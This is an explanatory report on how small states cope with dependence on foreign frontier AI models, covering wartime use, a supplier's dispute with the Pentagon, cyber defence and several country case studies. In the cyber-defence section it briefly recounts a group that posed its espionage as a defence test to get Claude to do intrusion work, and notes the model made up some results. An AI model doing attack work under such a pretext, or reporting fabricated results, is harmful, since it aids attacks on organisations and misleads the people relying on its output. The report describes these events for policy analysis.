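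Small installations are much easier to protect than large ones. The 64-chip installation described earlier for Kimi K3 needs about 150 kilowatts, so an army could run it in a bunker on a diesel generator. A 200-megawatt data centre has rows of cooling equipment visible from the air, and an attacker can shut the site down by destroying some of that equipment. A model in the bunker also keeps working if somebody cuts the country's undersea cables. In wartime, a modest model that the country can keep running may therefore be more useful than a frontier model hosted on another continent.

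### When the supplier objects

According to CSIS, the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but in early 2026 it demanded that the company allow "any lawful use" instead. The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, links the dispute to Claude's reported use in the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

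Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours. Yet the military kept using Claude in its strikes on Iran, and a Washington Post report reprinted by The News International said the Pentagon could find it difficult to give up the model.

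The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August, federal judge Rita Lin struck down one of the two designations as retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). In September, an appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request.

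The facts in the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) matter more to a foreign buyer than who eventually wins the case. The majority wrote that limits trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A separate dispute, over whether the contract allowed a particular use, arose during a military operation overseas. A buyer can renegotiate a contract, but a model trained to refuse a task will still refuse it on a disconnected machine.

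Anthropic is cautious because, it says, AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A small state might well agree and want the same limits, but it would still be relying on somebody else to set them.

The Pentagon could punish its supplier, which says it lost billions of dollars in business, and replace it with an eager rival. A defence ministry that spends $10 million a year can't punish a supplier that way and may struggle to replace one. It will mostly have to accept the developer's terms, so it should find out what they forbid before it builds anything on the model. Its officers can test the model on a few hundred realistic tasks, such as planning an artillery strike, and record every refusal. If the model refuses something essential, they can give that task to an open-weight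 or narrow model. A drone that has to steer itself after jamming cuts its radio link needs a small model on board, because it can't reach one hosted abroad.

Gupta gives two examples of companies withholding services in wartime. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service there. During the Iran war the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of the region at the White House's request. Customers could not overrule either decision, whether the company made it alone or at a government's request.

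Gupta also fears a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows a model down or secretly makes it worse. Gupta's example is a targeting system delayed by 200 milliseconds. That delay would matter in missile guidance, but it would hardly matter in a language model that already takes 80 seconds to write a 4,000-token answer at 50 tokens a second. A secret fall in accuracy is more dangerous, because an analyst might act on a bad answer without knowing that anything had changed.

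Wartime use also changes the earlier calculation of when a fallback is worth its price. In that calculation, a year's access was worth 100, so losing it for 1 percent of the time meant a loss of only 1, too little to justify a fallback that cost 4. If access is worth ten times as much during a war, and the whole 1 percent falls in wartime, the expected loss rises to 10. A fallback that does 80 percent of the work then saves 8, twice what it costs. An army should therefore consider when a cut-off is likely, as well as how long it might last.

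### What the United States requires for itself

In June 2026, the same month his administration cut off foreign users, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires American security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their forces depend on. It also bars anyone from materially changing such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

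The agencies must use a diverse range of suppliers. They had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in the best models from several companies. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Exceptions can last no more than a year. HSF Kramer describes the overall American approach as seeking unrestricted access to AI for the government while limiting access abroad.

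A small state can write part of this into its own contracts, but it can't stop a foreign company from obeying its own government. A closed model running on foreign machines will therefore never meet the American standard, though an open-weight model running on the state's own machines can.

The standard is also useful for sorting military systems. For each one, the ministry can ask who could disable or alter it, and whether the forces could still fight without it. If a foreigner could switch it off and the forces couldn't fight without it, the ministry should use a model it controls, even a weaker one. It can use the best foreign model for work that would survive an interruption, such as training, logistics studies and searching for flaws in peacetime.

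### Attackers keep their models

Cyber defence is harder to categorise because it needs the best models and can't be interrupted. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a state can be denied frontier models for defence while still facing attackers with similar capabilities. Attackers can steal a model, misuse an ordinary account or remove the safeguards from open weights.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude accounts to spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic believes the group was working for the Chinese state. The group told Claude that the work was a test of defences. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. It broke into only a small number of the targets, and it made up some results, so the group had to check them by hand.

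The June shutdown would have stopped such a group too, because Anthropic turned the models off for everybody. A more selective order might be worse for defenders, because if the developer checked nationality, an honest foreign ministry would lose access at once, while spies could keep using the models with stolen or false American identities.

Ordinary criminals can also badly harm small states. In 2022, before attackers had any of these models, Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a ransomware campaign against its government.

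### Priority access for defenders

One remedy is to let trusted defenders use a powerful model before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos through Project Glasswing. The exemptions of 26 June suggest how an export order could preserve such access. Commerce approved named organisations together with their foreign staff, and it could put allied countries' cyber agencies on a similar list in advance. Woodward and Rogoyski also call for allied exemptions, but this would require a considerable change in policy, since Britain failed to get one in June.

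The value of priority access depends on how early it starts. Suppose a state has 600 serious flaws in its systems and can find and fix 100 a month with a frontier model. Attackers get a comparable open-weight model after five months. If the state gets access on the first day, it has 100 flaws left when the attackers catch up. If it gets access three months late, it has 400 left. Hiring enough engineers to fix 200 a month would cut the remaining flaws from 400 to 200, so a state that can't get earlier access can still make up some of the lost time.

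Small states also benefit from other people's access. When a company uses Mythos to fix a widely used browser, Costa Rica can install the fix like everyone else. A state needs its own access mainly for software that nobody else uses, such as the programs that run its tax system or power grid. It could therefore ask for limited access, perhaps six weeks of supervised use for one vetted team, which a developer can grant more easily than a permanent account.

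Each new member of a priority access group makes a leak more likely, and a leak would end the head start for every member. The developer and the American government therefore have good reason to keep the group small, and they can remove a member at any time.

### Satellites and aircraft

States have depended on foreign military technology before. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe was a US ally and had never been cut off, but it built its own system, Galileo, because no assurance was fully credible. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars.

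They think the parallel with AI is close, and the motives are indeed similar. Since June 2026, allies have had better grounds for doubt than Europe had with GPS, and private companies as well as a government now control the service. The parallel is much weaker on whether a substitute would work. Galileo began its first services in 2016, sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading GPS, and was still useful because ships didn't need more precise positions than before. A frontier model that arrived sixteen months late would already be outdated for cyber defence. Leicht estimates that a joint AI project would cost $500 billion over four years, many times what the satellite systems cost.

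Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is a more useful precedent for planning fallbacks than for frontier projects. Ordinary phones now use it together with GPS, so Europe's backup is in daily use and nobody has to switch to it in an emergency. A ministry's open-weight model can work the same way if it handles part of the routine work all year.

Countries that buy foreign combat aircraft also depend on their supplier, but the effects of losing it come more slowly, and an air force can keep flying for a while. India bought Rafale fighters from France but did not get the source code for their radar, mission computer or electronic warfare equipment, Gupta reports. It needs French permission to make substantial changes, including adding its own weapons. Iran bought American F-14s before its 1979 revolution. After losing its supplier, it kept some of them flying for four decades with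 hoarded, smuggled and home-made parts.

| | GPS | Combat aircraft | Closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can withhold | The signal, or some of its accuracy | Parts, updates and permission to make changes | The whole service, or newer versions |
| How quickly the user feels it | At once | Over months or years | At once |
| What the supplier learns from normal use | Nothing, because receivers only listen | Roughly how much the aircraft fly, from orders for parts | The content of requests, if they go to its machines |
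| Can the user prepare? | Yes, with receivers that use several systems | Yes, by storing parts | Partly, with a weaker model and finished work |

A closed model can thus be cut off suddenly, like a satellite signal, and is subject to restrictions on changes, like a fighter. Open weights give a state more freedom than India has with its Rafales, because the state's engineers can retrain the model for their own equipment without asking permission. Software can also be easier to replace than a fleet of aircraft that has to last thirty years, provided the defence ministry hasn't tied its secret systems to one model, as the Pentagon did.

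A small state could also use arms purchases to bargain for access to AI models. Governments that buy aircraft negotiate for years over parts, training and support, often directly with the seller's government, and the sums are large enough to get ministers' attention. A state about to spend $5 billion on American fighters has far more influence in those talks than a $10 million AI contract would give it. It could ask the US to add its cyber agency to the list of trusted defenders as part of the same deal.

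## What have particular states chosen?

No government is known to have tied an arms purchase to model access. Most agreements that governments have signed are cheaper and vaguer than such a deal would be. Singapore, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Switzerland and Rwanda all use foreign AI, but they differ widely in what they have done to limit the risk of losing access to it.

### Four approaches

Chatham House sorts the choices open to middle powers into four approaches: specialise, align, share and hedge. A state that specialises concentrates its money on one or two parts of the supply chain until others can't do without what it supplies. It can then offer this in exchange for long-term access to models. Sharing means pooling money, rules and bargaining power with other states, as the European Union tries to do. Alignment and hedging are described earlier.

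Chatham House recommends alignment for states with acute security threats, limited technical capacity or strong existing ties to a superpower. On this reasoning, Estonia should align. Chatham House recommends hedging for states that have deep expertise, can afford to run several systems and face no immediate threat to their existence, and it names Singapore and Japan as examples.

The paper came out in February 2026, four months before the American order, and its definition of hedging now looks too broad. Japan, its main example, relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for computing and frontier models, and adds domestic telecoms firms and Japanese-language models for government services. This protects Japan if one company fails, but a single order from Washington could still stop much of the system. A stricter test of a hedge is how much would keep working if one government cut off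 access.

### What Singapore told its parliament

On 5 May 2026, five weeks before the American order, members of Singapore's parliament asked about the new hacking abilities of AI models. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), answered that the government did not have access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. Because the government could not test the model, it relied on published evaluations, intelligence about attacks, and partners who had access. The ministry said the government did not assume it would always get new frontier models early.

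MDDI played down the loss. It described Mythos as part of a continuum because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do similar things and was more widely available. It also expected open models to catch up within months, and a Chinese open-weight model roughly had by September. But Mythos and GPT-5.5 were both unusually large advances, so defenders did face a sudden change, even though it came from two companies.

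According to Shanmugam (2026), in *Opening ceremony of the Milipol Tech X Summit 2026*, a sophisticated group known as UNC3886 had already targeted Singapore's telecoms networks in 2025, and the defence lasted eleven months. On the day the ministry answered, the country's cyber agency wrote to the boards of every company that runs critical infrastructure. MDDI mostly advised basic measures that don't require Mythos: knowing which systems you have, fixing flaws faster and monitoring continuously.

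On 7 July, a week after Washington lifted its order, the ministry had to answer more direct questions from Kenneth Tiong, an opposition MP. He asked whether Singapore needs continued access to frontier AI, how the government would secure that access against further American restrictions, and, if Singapore doesn't need it, how far behind the frontier would be acceptable.

MDDI replied in writing that frontier models are "helpful for specific use cases", such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that such uses make up a small proportion of demand and capable models were already available for most other work. It expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access, and concluded that Singapore should be realistic and make the most of what it can get. For resilience, the ministry would work with several providers and argue internationally for an open AI ecosystem.

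This answer is unusually frank, and it fits the evidence on translation, filing and other routine work. But the few tasks that need a frontier model can still account for much of the value. For example, if 5% of the government's AI tasks need a frontier model, and each is worth ten times as much as an ordinary task, they account for about a third of the total value.

The ministry also gave no figure for an acceptable lag. A single figure would have meant little, but the ministry could have given one for each kind of work so that MPs could check whether the government's suppliers and fallbacks met it.

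### Tiong's criticism

Tiong had raised the problem before the order. In May, the government published the final recommendations of its Economic Strategy Review, a plan for growth and jobs that relies heavily on companies adopting AI. The Online Citizen's *Kenneth Tiong warns ESR omits critical frontier AI access risk facing Singapore* (2026) reports Tiong's response the next day. The review called for buffers and diverse suppliers in energy, food and supply chains, but not for AI models. Tiong concluded that Singapore was building an AI hub "on an assumption we do not control".

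Events supported Tiong's argument within a month. After the order, Roy Ka-Wei Lee argued similarly in *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (The Straits Times, 2026). Lee gives the example of a bank's AI assistant that stops working while a customer abroad is trying to check a suspicious payment.

Tiong also worries about price. He pays about $200 a month for an AI coding subscription and thinks investors are subsidising it, as they once subsidised cheap taxi rides. If prices rose to cover the full cost, smaller firms might drop out of a strategy that depends on everyone using AI. He declared a commercial interest as a director of a company that makes AI applications.

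His main proposal draws on Leicht's work. Singapore would help cloud companies build data centres in Southeast Asia on favourable terms, in return for contracts guaranteeing access to frontier models. Tiong sees Singapore's strength as its skill in recycling water, which data centres need for cooling and much of the region lacks. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* recommends a similar exchange, in which Australia would approve American data centres only in return for commitments to provide access.

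Singapore's expertise in cooling data centres might win it better prices or an early place in a programme, but it seems too weak to prevent a cut-off from foreign models. Unlike Australia, Singapore has little land to offer, and many of the new data centres would be in other countries. A host government could cut the power to a running site, but Singapore could not if it had only advised on the cooling. Cloud companies could also hire Singapore's engineers without promising access to models.

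### Agreements and working systems

Singapore has meanwhile signed agreements with several AI companies. The Microsoft agreement dates from 12 June, the same day as the American order.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Main terms | What it does for access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mistral | Joint research with the home affairs ministry's technology agency | Extends work on models that the agency runs itself |
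| 20 May | OpenAI | More than S$300 million from OpenAI, and a laboratory with over 200 jobs | Promises wider access to AI tools, with no announced guarantee of supply |
| 12 June | Microsoft | Joint research on AI safety and security | Commits the parties to develop a framework for "trusted access" |
| 14 October | Anthropic | Testing, economic research and use in business and government | Gives no priority before commercial release |

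OpenAI has committed to spend the sum reported in MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, so the agreement looks cheap for the government. In return, OpenAI gets a base in Asia and engineers close to banks, hospitals and ministries. The Microsoft framework could matter more to the cyber-defence team, but according to TechNode Global, the two sides still have to write it.

Anthropic's agreement came with an office. A co-founder also said the company was working to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, but gave no date (Young and Yeo, 2026, *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). Running the models on local machines would help ministries that must keep data in the country, but it would not protect the state from another American order. It could even weaken Singapore's legal position, because sending a model's weights there is more clearly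 an export than answering questions over the internet.

The systems officials already use give a better idea of how much Singapore depends on AI. Pair, the government's own assistant, has more than 73,000 monthly active users, according to the *NAIS update*, Singapore's May 2026 revision of its national AI strategy. Officials have also built more than 31,000 chatbots for tasks such as budgeting and procurement. A tool at the transport authority has cut the time it takes to report on a system's security weaknesses from two weeks to one day.

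The strategy doesn't name the model behind Pair, so it is unclear whether another cut-off would affect Pair. It says chips may be scarce and includes plans for more computing at home and abroad, but none for the loss of a model. Under the earlier assumptions for Kimi K3, each chip could serve 75 officials, so Pair's monthly users would need about 970 chips. Singapore's main research supercomputer for AI has 320. The real requirement could be much lower, because many of these officials probably send fewer than 20 requests a day and a smaller model might be enough, but someone would have to work it out before an emergency.

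The home affairs ministry has gone further. Its technology agency, HTX, runs its own Nvidia machines and worked with Mistral to train a family of models called Phoenix. By April, officers were using the smallest model to summarise complex information, and a larger one that can analyse images and documents was due within days.

HTX wants control of its AI because police data is sensitive and general-purpose models may not know local law or police terms. It still uses commercial clouds for less sensitive work (Giam, 2026, *Why sovereign AI is key to scaling public safety impact*). By June it had released ten AI applications and planned another 30 for later in the year. It employs nearly 300 AI scientists and engineers, far more than the ten assumed earlier for a small fallback.

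Phoenix therefore gives one ministry a working system under national control. An American order could not switch it off, but replacement chips would still have to come from Nvidia, so it passes only part of the stricter test of a hedge. It would not replace Mythos for finding unknown flaws. The strategy for the rest of the government is to use several suppliers, but three of the four companies in the table are American.

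### Singapore since October

By October, Singapore's government was putting more weight on using AI and on reliable computing. *Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment* (Yu, 2026) describes a move from pilot projects to wider use in companies and whole industries. This was more a change of emphasis than of direction. In *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at Launch of Singtel Digital InfraCo*, Tan recalled that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had already said in the 2026 budget that Singapore's advantage was in deploying AI well and quickly, not in building the largest models.

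Cyber defence still pushes Singapore towards depending on foreign models. Its cybersecurity strategy, launched on 13 October, aims to use the "best available" AI models, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026). Under that wording, a supplier could decide what Singapore gets. On the same day, K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said that countries "are all now dependent on these major tech companies". AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports that he had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to tell governments promptly when something goes wrong.

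Shanmugam compared the strongest cyber tools to powerful weapons. He thought there was good reason to control who gets them, and he did not demand open access. A state that takes this view can hardly object to restrictions in principle, so it has to argue that it belongs on the approved list.

Singapore is also trying to stay on good terms with both superpowers. It belongs to the American-led Pax Silica group, and in September MDDI told parliament that China had invited it to join WAICO. The ministry said it would consider the invitation on its merits and alongside Singapore's other relations with China. Singapore loses little by waiting, since it can download Chinese models without joining.

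The American chip rule in November tested this position. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said Singapore would make sure legitimate businesses kept "trusted access" to AI infrastructure, as CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026) reports. Her government can't grant the licences itself, but it can check customers and investigate smuggling, which may make American officials more willing to grant them.

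### The United Kingdom

Britain has more to bargain with than Singapore and has explained its strategy in more detail. On 8 July 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described a "ladder of strategic leverage" to MPs (record of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Britain would first get enough of what it cannot make, above all chips, then find more suppliers, and finally build its own products in a few chosen areas.

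On the first step, Narayan said he had negotiated for 100,000 AI chips to be installed in Britain, which he called the largest deployment in Europe. The government also supports "AI growth zones", where data centres get faster planning decisions. Narayan put private investment in the zones at more than £28 billion and said almost none of the money was public. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* says that having data centres at home helps the country protect sensitive data, gain more from AI and cope with global shocks.

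In January 2025 the UK government promised a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity, starting with a new supercomputer. The chair of a House of Commons committee said that by 2026 the country had two national supercomputers and about 1.6 gigawatts of total data-centre capacity, and that many British firms rely on overseas cloud services.

For the second step, Narayan had approached British chip firms and the American firms Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova. The American firms could help Britain bargain with Nvidia, but not if Washington stopped exports from all of them.

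The third step is what Chatham House calls specialisation. Britain wants to design chips for inference and to lead in kinds of AI other than language models, such as computer vision and drug discovery. Its Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies, has up to £500 million, little more than a thousandth of Leicht's estimate for a joint frontier project. Narayan said the government was not trying to spend a huge amount of public money on a frontier language model. The money may well produce useful companies, but their products are unlikely to replace Claude in a British ministry.

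The committee's chair asked how Britain could reduce its risk after the United States delayed British access to advanced models in June. Narayan replied with the ladder, although it deals mainly with chips, and mentioned no promise from Washington or from a developer.

The chips could still be useful in a cut-off if the government arranged it in advance. A civil service of half a million people would need about 6,700 of the 100,000 chips, or 7 percent, to run Kimi K3 on the earlier assumptions. The companies that own the chips will have their own customers. A data centre full of American companies' work would therefore give Britain little protection unless the government had a contract giving it the right to take over part of the capacity, and had already chosen and tested a model.

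Britain's most distinctive asset is AISI, its testing institute, which had tested more than 30 models by late April, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. The Carnegie Endowment says that privileged access to models enables national security and growth, and that a British industry has grown up around the institute, employing more than 12,500 people to check AI systems.

This access lets a few specialists examine a model for a limited time. It does not give hospitals or tax offices the right to use the model afterwards, and developers can leave AISI out, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1. It does reliably give Britain early knowledge, which helps its agencies warn others and prepare. Other states get some of that benefit for free by reading published evaluations, and AISI's are among the most detailed. Singapore, for example, could read these even though it could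 not test Mythos.

### Estonia, Switzerland and Rwanda

Estonia has 1.4 million people and a hostile neighbour, and it runs most public services online. Its best-known AI agreement is for schools. In February 2025, OpenAI announced that Estonia would give pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades ChatGPT Edu from that September. The programme, AI Leap, was due to start with about 20,000 pupils. The government wants young people to learn to use AI well, and it runs the programme with private companies. The price of the licences is unclear.

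Estonia bought its school chatbot from a foreign supplier, but this dependence carries little risk because losing the chatbot for 18 days would do little harm. To protect essential services, Estonia has kept copies of its most important registers in a "data embassy" since the late 2010s. This is a server room in Luxembourg with legal protection similar to an embassy's. If Russia occupied or destroyed the data centres in Estonia, the state would still have records of its citizens and their property. Estonia could also keep a fallback AI model there, but it is not known to have one.

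Switzerland, with nine million people, has had its own model, Apertus, since September 2025. Under the earlier assumptions about chips and rental prices, the final training run would have cost about $9 million. This estimate excludes staff, failed experiments and the supercomputer, which uses Nvidia chips.

Switzerland's Apertus model is already in use in Ticino. Singapore's government also lists the Swiss AI initiative among the partners that helped build its SEA-LION language models. This collaboration is a modest form of pooling, in which each country keeps its own programme and needs neither a treaty nor a $500 billion budget.

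Rwanda, a low-income country, relies on foreign AI under much more generous terms. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a three-year memorandum with its government on health, education and public services. It includes training, Claude access for government software developers, and usage credits. An earlier education agreement provided 2,000 Claude Pro subscriptions for teachers, which would cost about $480,000 a year at the usual price of $20 a month. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have also pledged $50 million for AI in 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda.

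Rwanda hopes to improve care where doctors are scarce, and the suppliers get experience in a market they hardly know. The programmes are recent, and announcements of licences and clinics don't show how many patients have benefited. The June order would not have ended Rwanda's access to Claude altogether, since older models stayed available. Rwanda's greater risk is that the credits run out or a donor changes its priorities after clinics have reorganised their work.

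### How the choices compare

The British and Singaporean responses to the June order are on record. It is less clear whether the order changed anything in Estonia, Switzerland or Rwanda, because all three made their main choices before it.

| State | Main supply | Fallback | Leverage | Response to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Commercial models, with mostly American partners | Phoenix in the home affairs ministry; no announced plan for the whole government | Technical skill, trusted rules and a regional base for companies | Use more suppliers and accept some limits |
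| United Kingdom | American closed models | Chips in Britain that could run open weights, without an announced model or plan | AISI, chip design and a large market | Asked for an exemption and failed; continued to build leverage |
| Estonia | American services, including ChatGPT Edu in schools | Copies of state data in Luxembourg; no known fallback model | Little alone, more through the EU | Unclear |
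| Switzerland | Mostly foreign models | Apertus, which is already in use for some work | Research and computing expertise | Unclear |
| Rwanda | Subsidised American models | None known beyond older ways of working | Very little, apart from a place to try health services | Unclear |

Chatham House's categories describe parts of these strategies better than whole countries. Singapore hedges in its home affairs ministry but relies mainly on American companies elsewhere. Britain plans to specialise in chips and science but in practice aligns with the United States on frontier models. Estonia is aligned on AI and shares through the EU. Switzerland has built a national model for the work where control matters most, which Chatham House would count as part of a hedge. Rwanda fits none of the categories well, since it has too little to bargain with and too little money to mix suppliers freely.

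### Wealth, alliances and threats

Wealth explains much of the difference in fallbacks. The small Kimi K3 installation described earlier would cost about $700 per official each year, which is a minor expense in Singapore or Switzerland but most of GDP per person in Rwanda. Woodward and Rogoyski note that price and infrastructure can cut a country off from defensive AI just as an export decision can. A poor state could do better with a smaller model on a few machines, or a share of a regional installation.

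Britain could easily afford a fallback but has announced none for its whole government, so money doesn't explain its choice. It seems to see itself as a future AI power and to spend on laboratories and industries accordingly. Singapore's leaders say openly that their country won't lead the frontier, which may have made it easier to train a modest model for a specific job.

Alliances have mattered less than ministers might expect. Of these five states, only the United Kingdom was among the eighteen close allies favoured by the Diffusion Framework of January 2025. Estonia, a NATO member on Russia's border, was in the same middle tier as Rwanda. In June 2026 the American order treated all five alike. Britain's alliance with the United States got its request heard in Washington and has probably helped AISI work with American developers over several years, but it did not restore access to the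 models any sooner.

Different threats can lead states to opposite choices. Estonia's territory is at risk, so it keeps a copy of its data abroad. Singapore's home affairs ministry is more worried about losing control of police data, so it keeps its models and machines in Singapore. Both states face capable hackers and would benefit from the best models, yet neither has announced guaranteed access to them. Chatham House's advice that threatened states should align is therefore incomplete, because alignment can bring a state military protection without access to these models.

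### Untested bets

Britain and Singapore are both betting that a developer with staff and data centres in a country will defend that country's access to its models. The June order was a poor sign, but the bet could still succeed in a slower dispute over licences or customer lists, when the company would have time to argue.

Britain is also betting that five years is soon enough to build leverage. Narayan hopes that data centres will be using British chips within three to five years. Chips take a long time to design and manufacture, and buyers will compare Britain's with whatever Nvidia sells by then. If AI progress slows, Britain may have a valuable industry and more influence over access. If progress continues at the speed METR measured, Britain will depend on American goodwill for access to several generations of frontier models before it has that influence.

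Singapore is betting that frontier models will remain important for only a small part of its work. This is reasonable today but may be wrong in two years, as agents take on longer tasks and more offices build their work around them. Unlike Britain's bet, this one is easy to check. Every few months, the government could run its most valuable tasks on Phoenix, on an open-weight model and on the best American model, and publish how many only the American model could do.
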